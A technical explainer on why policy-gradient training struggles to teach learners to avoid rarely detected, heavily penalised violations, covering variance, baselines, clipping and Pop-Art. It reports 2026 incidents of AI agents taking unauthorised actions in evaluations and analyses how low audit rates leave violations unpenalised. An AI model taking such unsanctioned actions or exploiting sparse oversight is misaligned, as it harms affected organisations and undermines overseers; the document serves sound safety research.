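# Training reinforcement learners against rare, very large penalties

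## Rare penalties and how policy-gradient training works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, usually called the learner or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number for how well things went (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour so that the reward tends to rise. Engineers train robots and game-playing programs this way, and AI companies use it in the later training of large language models. A penalty is a negative reward. A designer who wants to rule out some act, here called a violation, can attach a large penalty to it. This is difficult when the learner seldom commits the violation, or when nobody notices most of its violations, because thousands of attempts may then go by without a penalty.

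*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) says that a car learning to drive may go slowly but must not hit a pedestrian, even at the start of training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) trains a learner to hedge a financial option against very rare, very severe losses. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's Claude models, acting as agents, gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in six of 141,006 test runs.

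### The REINFORCE update

A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s. Adjustable numbers θ, in practice the weights of a neural network, determine these probabilities. An episode is one complete run of the task, from start to final reward. For a language model, an episode is one transcript. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that many implementations treat the model's whole answer as a single action.

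Policy-gradient methods estimate, from sampled episodes, how to change θ so that average reward rises. Write p(τ) for the probability of an episode τ under the current policy and R(τ) for its total reward. The average reward is then

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ), summed over all possible episodes.

Only p(τ) depends on θ, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) is Σ ∇p(τ) R(τ). Nobody can compute that sum over all episodes. But calculus gives ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and the substitution turns the sum into an average over episodes that the policy itself generates:

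∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log p(τ) ].

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because θ does not affect them. What remains is

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm (1992) samples an episode and moves θ a small step η along the quantity inside the brackets. A positive reward makes the actions in the episode more likely, a negative reward makes them less likely, and the change grows with the size of the reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refines this by weighting each action only by the rewards that follow it, since an action cannot influence earlier rewards. A penalty at the end of an episode still counts against every action in it, including the harmless ones.

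The formula has no term for how probable a penalty is. A penalty enters through R(τ), in episodes where it actually fell.

### Baseline, advantage and critic

Raw rewards make a poor yardstick. If every episode earns between 90 and 110, REINFORCE makes everything it samples more likely, and the differences that matter show up only slowly. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the reward to be expected anyway:

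θ ← θ + η (R(τ) − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ).

Subtracting b does not change the average update direction, as long as b does not depend on the action taken. The action probabilities add up to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy, and so does b∇log π. R(τ) − b estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than the baseline expectation.

A baseline can be as simple as the average reward of a batch. For language models it is often the average score of other answers to the same prompt, as in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason. The alternative is a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the current situation. Its predictions can also stand in for rewards later in the episode. The advantage of a step is then the reward just received, plus the critic's prediction for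 the next situation, minus its prediction for the current one. This reduces the noise but introduces the critic's own errors.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that critics' value estimates were off by about 50% on a simulated walking task. The critics still helped, since agents trained without any baseline ended with only slightly more than a tenth of the reward. Even with a critic, the gradient estimates were noisy at ordinary sample sizes.

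### A learner with one choice

An invented example shows how the update responds to a rare penalty. In each episode, the learner either complies and receives a reward of 0, or commits a violation and receives a reward of g = 0.2. An overseer catches each violation with probability q = 1/1000 and then subtracts a penalty of M = 1000. The learner initially commits a violation with probability v = 0.5.

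The expected penalty per violation is q times M, which is 1. A violation therefore earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 on average, against 0 for compliance, so a learner that maximises average reward should comply. The margin is wide, since with this q any penalty above 200 would make violation worse than compliance on average.

Let a single parameter θ control the choice, with v = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and θ = 0 at the start. At that point, ∇log π is +0.5 for a violation and −0.5 for compliance. Without a baseline, each episode contributes one of three amounts to the gradient.

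| Episode | Probability | Reward | Push on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner complies | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner violates, no penalty | 0.4995 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Learner violates, penalty | 0.0005 | −999.8 | −499.9 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the pushes average −0.2, so the true gradient correctly points towards compliance. But all of the downward pull comes from the last row, which occurs once in 2,000 episodes. In a batch without a penalty, the average push is about +0.05, towards violation.

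A baseline does not fix this. Suppose the batch has equal numbers of violating and compliant episodes and no penalties. Its average reward is 0.1, so violations have an advantage of +0.1 and compliance has one of −0.1, and every episode pushes θ up by 0.05. The correct baseline, −0.4, would not help either. It changes the pushes from individual episodes, but their average in such a batch is still about +0.05.

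A penalty changes the learner only if the learner has sampled it or can anticipate it. Saunders and colleagues state that without prior knowledge, a model-free learner, which has no model of how its environment works, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. They say model-based learners have some advantage. Practice in a simulator can also help if its lessons carry over to the real task. In their scheme, a human blocks a dangerous action just before it happens and gives the learner a penalty instead, so the learner samples the penalty without causing the accident.

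An accurate critic is another way to anticipate penalties. Suppose any penalty arrives some steps after the violation, and the critic correctly values the learner's position at −0.4 before the choice, −0.8 after it violates (including the 0.2 it gains) and 0 after it complies. Violating then has an advantage of −0.4 and complying has one of +0.4. Every episode pushes θ by −0.2, the exact gradient, whether or not a penalty occurs. However, an ordinary critic also has to learn the −0.8 value from sampled penalties.

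### Two kinds of rarity

The chance that an episode contains a penalty is v times q. Either factor can make it small, and the remedies differ.

When v is small, the policy seldom commits the act, and as training reduces violations, it also reduces the supply of penalised examples. Saunders and colleagues encountered this problem with agents learning the video game Pong. They declared one region of the screen catastrophic and set the penalty for entering it higher than the reward an agent could earn in a whole game. At first, human oversight kept the agent out. Later, the agent was penalised for entering but not blocked. It mostly stayed away, but its rate of catastrophes settled at a low level above zero. The researchers attributed this to forgetting: the agent had to cause catastrophes from time to time to relearn how bad they were. The agent was a small network in 2017, and the result does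 not settle whether a large language model would forget in the same way. Even so, severe penalties did not eliminate catastrophes in that experiment, although the overseer was catching nearly all of them.

When q is small, violations occur but the overseer misses most of them. In the one-choice example, the learner starts out violating in half of its episodes and benefits from 999 of every 1,000 violations. An overseer who pays for ten times as many audits (close checks of single episodes) raises q from 1/1000 to 1/100, and can then cut M to 100 while keeping the expected penalty at 1. Spending can raise q only so far, because q is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit recognises the violation. If auditors miss half of the violations they examine, as they well might with a subtly dishonest argument in a debate between AI systems, then auditing every episode raises q only to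 1/2.

Checking more transcripts does not raise a small v. If a policy commits a violation once in a million episodes, an overseer who reads every transcript will still find only about one violation per million episodes. Getting more examples requires changing what the learner encounters or how it behaves in training.

The Anthropic case involves both factors. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so v was small. Detection was also poor. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic began a large review of its transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, which shows how far a search can raise q. The runs were evaluations rather than training, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the prompts told the models that they had none, so the figures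 are weak evidence of how often a model would break a rule it understood.

Other cases from 2026 suggest similar problems with detection. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation. Although these actions were not rare, the institute learned of them through general security monitoring that flagged unusual traffic. It now plans to monitor evaluations as they run. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months later.

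Sometimes q depends on chance rather than on an overseer. A driver who speeds past a school usually hits nobody, and a trader with a badly hedged position usually faces a calm market. Spending more on audits would not change these odds, unless the audits penalised the risky act itself, such as the speeding. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) studies a hedging problem of this kind. Extreme market moves are rare, and the more extreme the losses of interest, the fewer observations there are to estimate them from.

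### From a penalty to a changed policy

REINFORCE has one step between the reward and the parameters. Modern trainers have several. The most familiar is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can usefully move action probabilities. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, went through its standard code and listed what it does beyond the published algorithm. With the charge that language-model training adds, a penalty passes through these stages:

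1. Sampling. The current policy generates a batch of episodes. A penalty that falls in none of them goes no further.
2. Reward scaling. The code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread. It also clips them to a preset range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10.
3. Advantage. The trainer subtracts the baseline, which comes from a critic or from a group of answers to the same prompt.
4. Clipped objective and KL charge. PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. As *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, further change in the favoured direction earns nothing once the ratio leaves a band around 1. The KL charge (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) makes it costly to depart from a frozen reference policy.
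5. Gradient clipping. If the overall length of the gradient exceeds 0.5, the code shrinks it to 0.5.
6. Adam. This optimiser turns the gradient into a change in the parameters, using running averages of past gradients and of their squares to set the size of each step.

Some language-model trainers subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, while GRPO normally makes it a separate term in the objective.

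Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details like these can strongly affect performance. They trained simulated walking robots with every combination of four such details, and PPO needed three of them, including reward scaling, to reach its best results. The code-level details accounted for most of PPO's advantage over an older method, trust region policy optimization. The researchers lacked the computing power to include reward clipping and gradient clipping in the full comparison, and those are the stages where a penalty of 1000 could lose most of its size.

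## Why rarity makes the learning signal noisy

A rare penalty of 1000 makes the learning signal noisy even before any code clips it. The gradient estimated from sampled episodes is reliable only when averaged over many more episodes than a typical batch holds. The learner with one choice is a simple case for working out how many more are needed.

### The variance of one episode

For this learner, ∇log π is 1 − v for a violation and −v for compliance. Without a baseline, only violations contribute to the estimate, and they earn g − qM on average, so the true gradient is

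v(1 − v)(g − qM) = 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.2.

The variance also requires the average of the squared estimate. A violation's squared reward averages g² − 2gqM + qM², or 999.64, nearly all of it from qM². Multiplying by v(1 − v)² = 0.125 gives an average squared estimate of 124.96, and subtracting the squared mean, 0.04, leaves a variance of 124.92. The standard deviation is therefore about 11, compared with a signal of 0.2.

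Relative variance is the variance divided by the square of the true gradient, here 124.92/0.04, or about 3,100. Averaging over n independent episodes divides it by n, so the learner needs about 3,100 episodes to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient, and about 312,000 to reduce it to a tenth of that size.

*Drowning in Routine* (2026), on training language-model agents over many turns, defines a signal-to-noise ratio as the size of the expected update divided by its standard deviation. Relative variance is one over the square of that ratio. The paper cites experiments by Roberts and Tedrake (2008) in which the ratio tracked how well a learner did in a fixed number of trials. In *SPEED-RL* (2025), a method for choosing training prompts for reasoning models, the expected improvement from one update depends on a similar ratio and approaches zero as the ratio does.

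### What a larger penalty buys

For any values of the four quantities, the example gives

relative variance = (g² − 2gqM + qM²) / (v(g − qM)²) − 1.

The obvious move is to raise M. With q = 1/1000 and v = 0.5, it has this effect:

| Penalty M | Expected penalty | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | about 50,000 |
| 500 | 0.5 | about 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 3,100 |
| 2,000 | 2 | about 2,500 |
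| 10,000 | 10 | about 2,100 |

Raising the penalty M reduces the relative variance a great deal at first. At M = 250 the expected penalty barely exceeds the gain from violating, so the true gradient is tiny compared with the noise. Once the expected penalty clearly outweighs the gain, a larger M increases signal and noise by almost the same factor, and the relative variance levels off near 1/(qv) = 2,000, however large the penalty.

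An appendix to *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose a gradient estimate with mean G is zero except with probability p. When it is nonzero, it must equal G/p, so its variance is G²(1/p − 1). The variance divided by the squared mean is therefore 1/p − 1, which doesn't depend on G. Here p is qv, or 1/2000, which gives a ratio of about 2,000. The ratio in the example starts higher because the penalties pull θ down by 0.25 on average while the gains from violating push it up by 0.05. The noise comes from the 0.25, but the signal is only the remaining 0.2, so the ratio is (0.25/0.2)² × 2,000, or about 3,100. A constrained learner, which estimates how often it incurs a cost instead of subtracting a penalty, has the same factor of 1/p in its relative variance.

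Severity is an even worse substitute for frequent detection. If the expected penalty for a violation stays at 1, the learner's incentive never changes, but the relative variance rises as detection becomes rarer. It is 1 when the overseer catches every violation and imposes a penalty of 1, and 29 when the overseer catches one in ten and imposes a penalty of 10. It reaches 310 at one in a hundred, 3,100 at one in a thousand, and 31,000 at one in ten thousand, growing as 1/q, where q is the probability of detection. A learner that could calculate expected rewards would treat all five schemes alike, but one that learns from samples needs roughly ten times as many episodes for each tenfold drop in detection below one in ten.

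### Most batches push towards violation

The variance doesn't show how lopsided the errors are. An episode avoids a penalty with probability 1 − qv = 0.9995, so a batch of 256 independent episodes avoids one with probability 0.9995^256, or 88%. (*Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (2019) uses the same formula for the chance that a batch contains at least one rare positive reward.) Batches without a penalty raise θ by about 0.05 on average, while a batch with a single penalty lowers it by about 1.9. The average change across both kinds of batch is −0.2, but few batches produce a change close to that.

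About 21% of batches of 3,100 episodes, the size at which signal equals noise, contain no penalty, and the learning signal from those batches points the wrong way. The trainer needs about 1,400 episodes per batch to include a penalty in half of its batches, and about 6,000 to include one in 95% of them. The 2026 appendix describes the same effect, in which an estimator is unbiased but a finite sample usually misses its rare, large values and gives an estimate far from the true mean.

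A small step size η makes learning more reliable despite this noise, but training takes longer. In 2,000 episodes at v = 0.5, unpenalised violations push θ up by a total of about 100 and the one expected penalty pushes it down by 500, both before multiplication by η. If η is 0.0001, these become 0.01 and 0.05, so the policy hardly changes between penalties and θ drifts slowly down, as it should. If η is 0.01, a run of 2,000 episodes without a penalty raises v from 0.5 to about 0.7.

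Measurements on ordinary tasks suggest that agents can learn despite noisy gradients. Ilyas and colleagues approximated the true gradient on a simulated humanoid with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000, a typical number. The agreement was poor and worsened as training went on, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative, but the agents kept improving. This is only partly reassuring for rare penalties. The humanoid collects rewards throughout its run, so even a bad estimate contains a little information about the desired behavior, whereas a batch in which no penalty occurs contains no information about the penalty.

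### The signal weakens as training succeeds

Suppose the learner improves and v falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The true gradient shrinks from −0.2 to −0.038 because v(1 − v) shrinks. Penalties now occur once in 20,000 episodes instead of once in 2,000, and the relative variance rises to about 31,000. Nearly 99% of batches of 256 episodes contain no penalty. If v falls further, to 0.005, the relative variance exceeds 300,000.

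Rare detection makes this worse but does not cause it. Even when detection is certain and the penalty is 1, the same fall in v raises the relative variance from 1 to 19. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) reports more generally that, in structured problems, variance relative to the squared gradient can rise sharply, and may grow without bound, as a policy nears the best one. Many analyses of training assume a fixed ceiling on this ratio.

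Something similar happens in language-model training with pass-or-fail rewards. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) proves that the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a question, so it peaks at 50%. *SPEED-RL* points out that the gradient vanishes at success rates of 0% and 100%, so the trainer can drop those questions without losing any signal. This is reasonable for arithmetic that the model has mastered, but less safe for a violation that the model has stopped committing for now and may commit again.

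A further test supports Saunders and colleagues' view that forgetting brings violations back. After their Pong agent had mastered the game, it still tried to enter the forbidden zone in about 1.2% of episodes, although a blocker stopped it and it received a penalty each time. When the researchers set the learning rate to zero, the rate of attempts fell to 0.3%. Making the agent always choose its most probable action did not help while learning continued (7.9%), but it brought the rate to zero once learning was switched off. Continued training was therefore causing most of the attempts. The probability the agent gave to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Unlike the learner with one choice, which is rewarded for violations that go unpenalised, this agent had no particular incentive to enter the zone, so forgetting was enough to cause the attempts without one.

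*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) showed that deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly, revisited catastrophes even on toy problems. Large negative rewards did not solve this, because the updates stopped discouraging a return once newer experience had displaced the catastrophic episodes from the agent's memory buffer. The paper proposed adding a second network that predicts imminent catastrophe, trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, with the dangerous ones stored permanently. A policy-gradient learner such as PPO has less protection against this forgetting, since it normally discards each batch soon after using it.

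### Accidents that are one in a billion

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, considered a self-driving car learning to overtake. A drive that ends in an accident earns −r, and any other drive earns between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly and successfully the car overtakes. If accidents have probability p, they contribute −pr to the average reward. When pr is negligible, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score better than a careful one. To hold the probability of an accident to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p.

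Their Lemma 3 gives the cost of doing so:

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)² ≈ pr², for r ≥ 1/p.

The first term is the accident's share of the average squared reward. The second is the largest possible value of the square of the average reward. In the paper's example, p is one in a billion, so r has to exceed a billion. If the designer sets r at ten billion, the variance is about 100 billion, while all other rewards in the task lie between −1 and 1.

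The lemma concerns the reward, but the gradient's variance follows easily from it. In the one-choice example, the reward has a variance of 499.7, close to the 499.8 given by pr². Each reward is then multiplied by +0.5 or −0.5, which divides its average square by four and gives a gradient variance of about 125. The condition r ≫ 1/p is only a rough guide to how large a penalty must be. To deter recklessness, a penalty must exceed the gain from recklessness divided by the added chance of an accident. This threshold is g/q = 200 in the example, while the condition compares the penalty with 1/(qv) = 2,000. A penalty can therefore be large enough to deter recklessness well before it meets the lemma's condition.

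Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if an accident occurs with probability p per drive, a learner must sample about 1/p drives on average before it meets one. They conclude that any algorithm optimising the average reward needs at least that many drives. This holds for a learner that starts with no knowledge of accidents and samples them at their natural rate. Training in a simulator that stages accidents more often avoids this limit.

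They responded by splitting the driving policy in two so that the learner was no longer responsible for safety. A learned part chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle, go ahead of it or keep its distance. A planner with no learned parts then finds the path that best fits those desires, subject to hard constraints. The path may not leave the road or pass close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time. The reward therefore no longer needs a billion-sized penalty. The researchers also shortened the stretch of driving used to judge some decisions from about 250 time steps to 20 or 30, because variance also grows with episode length.

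They tested the design in a simulated junction where cars from both sides must cross into each other's lanes, and described the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. The approach is attractive wherever a designer can define the forbidden act geometrically, though the planner still relies on predictions of where other cars will go. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, observe that formal safety methods rest on assumptions, such as bounded noise in a model of the system, that rare events make hard to check. An equivalent constraint for a dishonest argument is hard to imagine, because it would need a program that could recognise one reliably enough to block it, and an overseer with such a program would not need random audits.

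### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng also offer a theorem about rare events in deep learning generally. Divide the training samples into normal ones, A, and rare, safety-critical ones, B, and let ρ be the share in B. Write Y for the gradient that a single sample contributes. Suppose the normal samples' contributions average to zero. An estimator that keeps Y for samples in B and enters zero for all others then has the same average as the ordinary estimator and no greater variance. Suppose also that Y² is independent of whether the sample is in B. Then

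variance of the ordinary estimator ≥ (1/ρ) × variance of the estimator that uses only B.

If a fraction ρ of samples is critical, ignoring the rest cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one sample in a million is critical. The paper describes this factor's growth as exponential because it measures rarity in powers of ten.

Under the independence assumption, an uneventful mile produces gradients as large, on average, as a near-collision does. Liu and Feng argue that this is roughly true early in training, when the network's weights are still random, and they do not regard either condition as strictly necessary in practice. For a learner facing a severe penalty, however, the assumption is badly wrong. In the one-choice example, the squared gradient is about 250,000 for a penalised episode and 0.01 for an unpenalised violation. If B is the set of penalised episodes,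 discarding everything else lowers the variance only from 124.92 to 124.89. It also shifts the average gradient from −0.2 to −0.25, because the discarded violations do not average to zero. The noise in this example comes from the penalties themselves, whereas in Liu and Feng's setting it comes from the mass of ordinary data.

Their premises do imply a lower bound on relative variance, with one short extra step. If only B contributes to the average gradient, the relative variance is at least 1/ρ − 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, whatever the size of the penalty. If Y² is also independent of B, the bound rises to 1/ρ² − 1. For ρ = 1/1000, the two bounds are about a thousand and a million. A more severe penalty makes the rare episodes stand out from routine ones, which breaks the independence assumption and allows the relative variance to fall towards the first bound, but not below it.

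An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), warns against including only crashes in B. The set should also contain near misses, in which the car got into danger but avoided a collision, because the gradient depends on the reward for avoiding a crash as well as the penalty for having one. Conversely, the uneventful minutes before a crash may belong with the normal data. The one-choice example shows why the selection matters. If B contains every violation, penalised or not, the remaining episodes contribute exactly zero and the gradient is −0.2.

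Another advantage of near misses is that they are more common than disasters. Liu and Feng estimate that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would cover about 100 million miles per fatality. An overseer who can recognise and penalise close calls gets information from drives that ended well. Liu and Feng are also hopeful about models that generalise. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours, mostly without crashing, so it is evidently possible to learn caution without experiencing disasters.

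### What a baseline can remove

A baseline barely reduces this noise. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the variance into three parts, which come from visiting only some situations, trying only one action in each, and following only one course of events afterwards. A baseline affects only the second part.

The one-choice example has only one situation, so the first part is zero. The choice between violating and complying accounts for 0.04 of the variance, and the random audit that follows the choice accounts for 124.88. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) derives the baseline that minimises the variance for a given situation. Here that baseline is (1 − v)(g − qM), or −0.4. It removes the 0.04, which lowers the relative variance from 3,123 to 3,122.

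If the overseer instead catches every violation and imposes a penalty of 1, the same baseline removes all the variance, because nothing random happens after the choice. Tucker and colleagues expect baselines that depend on the action as well as the situation to help most where a single action has a large effect on the total reward, as when an agent steps off a cliff. But an agent that steps off a cliff always incurs the penalty, unlike one facing an audit that catches one violation in a thousand.

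A critic's predictions can reduce the remaining variance, as Tucker and colleagues found on a simulated humanoid. But learned critics fell well short of ideal ones, and improving the value estimates could reduce variance much more than making the baseline depend on the action.

Even a simple baseline has to be estimated from data, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that this only moves the variance somewhere else. Their objection holds for a batch of 256 episodes, whose average reward has a standard error of 1.4, more than three times the size of the expected reward of −0.4 that it is meant to estimate.

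## Reward scaling: value errors, reward clipping and normalised advantages

Multiplying every reward by the same constant leaves the relative variance unchanged, so the noise described above does not depend on the units of reward. But the units still affect how a neural network trains, because all situations share the network's weights and the designer chooses a step size before knowing how large the errors will be. One huge error can therefore undo a lot of earlier learning. To limit this, trainers rescale rewards, value targets or advantages. Most of these methods shrink M, and the one built into GRPO removes it.

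### An unscaled penalty

Suppose the critic already values a violation correctly, at −0.8. Its error is then 1 on an unpenalised violation and 999 on a penalised one. Critics usually minimise squared error, so in 1,000 violations, the 999 unpenalised ones contribute 999 to the total and the single penalised one contributes 998,001, or 99.9% of it.

The correction also affects predictions for other situations, because a critic's final layer typically adds the same bias term to every prediction. With a step size of 0.001, an error of 999 lowers that term by about 1, so the predicted reward for complying falls from 0 to about −1, although nothing about compliance has changed. That drop is five times the gain of 0.2 that the learner is supposed to weigh. The effect on earlier layers can be worse, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues,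 2016). Once the output weights have grown to fit large targets, the updates to the layers below grow with the square of the targets' size.

A bad value estimate then affects the policy. If a penalty lowers the critic's prediction for the start of an episode to −10, every ordinary episode seems about 10 better than expected until the critic recovers. The gradient for θ is then +5.1 after a violation and −5 after compliance. The average is still +0.05, but a learner that updates after every episode with η = 0.1 moves θ by about half a unit towards whatever it has just done. A chance run of the same choice can bring the policy close to always violating or always complying.

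The penalty also changes the policy directly. At v = 0.5, a penalised violation gives a gradient of −499.9 for θ. With η = 0.01, θ drops from 0 to −5 and the share of episodes with a violation falls from 50% to 0.7%. With η = 0.1, θ drops to −50 and a violation becomes practically impossible. The jump is in the right direction in this example, but a real policy makes many choices in an episode. A penalty at the end counts against all of them, so the same jump can wipe out useful behaviour.

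A later penalty also does not easily correct a policy that has reached the wrong extreme. At θ = 5, the learner violates in 99.3% of episodes, and ∇log π for a violation is 0.0067, down from 0.5 at the midpoint. With η = 0.01, a penalty that would have moved θ by 5 from the midpoint now moves it by 0.07.

Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) study this kind of collapse in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*. They used REINFORCE to train an agent in a two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10, trying 800 step sizes drawn from a range of twelve orders of magnitude. With small steps, training was slow but usually found a good policy. Just above the best step size, training times rose steeply and many runs failed. In the failed runs, the policy became nearly deterministic early on, so the agent stopped trying the actions that would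 have led to the better goal and its performance stayed on a plateau. PPO also deteriorated sharply just above its best step size, both here and on a simulated four-legged robot.

Jordan and colleagues varied the step size η but did not test large penalties. They point out, however, that the effect of an update depends on η multiplied by the length of the gradient, so a penalty of 1000 has the same effect as a very large step size in the one batch where it occurs. If a designer made η small enough for that batch, the learner would learn almost nothing from the other batches.

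### Clipping rewards

The crudest remedy is to clip rewards to a fixed range. The deep Q-network that learned dozens of Atari games clipped them to between −1 and 1 so that the same training parameters would work for every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn up to 1600 points, but the network received a reward of only 1, the same as for a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that such clipping makes an agent maximise how often it is rewarded instead of how much. They call this a good heuristic for Atari that does not carry over to other domains.

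Clipping a large penalty can reverse the incentive to avoid violations. If clipping replaces the reward of −999.8 with −c, a violation earns (1 − q)g − qc on average, and deterring it requires q > g/(g + c).

| Lowest reward allowed | Average reward for a violation, q = 1/1000 | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.8 | 1 in 5,000 |
| −10 | +0.19 | 1 in 51 |
| −5 | +0.19 | 1 in 26 |
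| −1 | +0.20 | 1 in 6 |

Engstrom and colleagues found the limits of 5 and 10 in standard PPO code. With any of the three limits, the optimal policy is to violate every time. More episodes will not help, because the limit changes the training objective and even a learner with perfect estimates would violate. Once M exceeds the limit, raising it further has no effect.

### Dividing by a running standard deviation

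Standard PPO code divides rewards before clipping them. On its own, this division is harmless if the divisor stays constant, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. In the one-choice example, the standard deviation of the reward is about 22.4. Dividing by it gives −44.7 for a penalised violation and +0.009 for an unpenalised one. The average for a violation is −0.036, which still favours compliance.

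Clipping after the division can remove most of the incentive to avoid violations, or reverse it, depending on a default limit that few users would think to check. With a limit of 10, the average reward for a violation is −0.001, which still discourages violations, but 97% of the incentive is lost. With a limit of 5, the average is +0.004, so training encourages violations.

The divisor also changes as it adapts to the data, which magnifies the gain from a violation before the first penalty and shrinks the penalty when it arrives. Before the first penalty, the only rewards are 0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the code scales the gain from a violation up to 2. If the first penalty arrives after 2,000 episodes and v has stayed near 0.5, unpenalised violations will have pushed θ up by about 1,000 in total, before multiplication by η. The penalty raises the running standard deviation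 to 22.4 and pushes θ down by only 22. With raw rewards, the violations would have pushed θ up by 100 and the penalty would have pushed it down by 500.

Some scaling is still hard to avoid. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained an actor-critic learner on Catch, a small game, with all rewards multiplied by a constant. At the normal scale the learner scored 0.99. With rewards 1,000 times larger it scored 0.002, close to random play, even though the rewards were no rarer. Adding Pop-Art, a normalisation method, brought the score back to 0.996, but it did not help when rewards were 1,000 times smaller than normal.

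### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, which van Hasselt and colleagues introduced, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The critic's last layer predicts a normalised value n(s), and its actual prediction is σn(s) + μ. Running averages of the targets and their squares supply the shift μ and the scale σ:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY, ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY², σ² = ν − μ².

When a new target Y arrives, the algorithm updates μ and σ first. Changing them would alter every prediction, so it also adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias b to compensate:

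w ← (σ_old/σ_new)w, b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new.

All predictions are now the same as before. The critic then takes a gradient step with (Y − μ)/σ as its target. Because σ was already updated using Y, the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in magnitude, however large Y is. For β = 0.0001, the bound is about 100.

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to ordinary training with the updates to all layers except the last divided by σ². This protects the shared layers from the true magnitude of the targets, but the last layer can still adapt to it, so M still affects the critic.

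In their first experiment, very large numbers were as rare as the audits in the one-choice example. A small network learned to convert binary numbers into integers between 0 and 1,023, but once in every 1,000 samples it received the number 65,535. Plain gradient descent worked best with a step size tiny enough to keep learning stable through these spikes, but it learned almost nothing between them. Normalising without preserving the outputs allowed a step size ten times larger, but each spike then made the predictions for ordinary numbers worse. Pop-Art used the larger step size without this problem and had much lower errors. Its best β was about 0.3, which limits a normalised target to about 1.5.

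The rare input in that experiment consisted of sixteen ones, a pattern that occurred nowhere else, so the network could learn a separate output for it. In a random audit, the transcript that incurs the penalty looks like the 999 that don't, so the correct prediction for all of them is the average, −0.8. Pop-Art keeps the rare target from badly disrupting the critic, but it can't reduce the number of penalties needed to estimate that average.

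On 57 Atari games, Pop-Art replaced reward clipping without lowering overall performance. It did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of them. The median difference across the games was +0.4% and the mean was +34%. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent began to hunt ghosts. Scores fell in some games. In Time Pilot, the agent went after a valuable mothership and earned fewer points in the long run than the clipped agent earned by shooting anything that moved.

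*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extends the method to actor-critic learners and normalises the policy's updates as well as the critic's. The learner's incentive then depends on β. With β = 0.3, the statistics cover only the last few episodes, which rarely include a penalty, so the incentive to take the risk is magnified as it is with the running standard deviation. With β = 0.0001, they cover about 10,000 episodes, which include five penalties at v = 0.5, and the incentive has the correct sign. But if v falls to 0.005, a penalty occurs only once in 200,000 episodes, and σ can shrink back to the scale of ordinary rewards between penalties.

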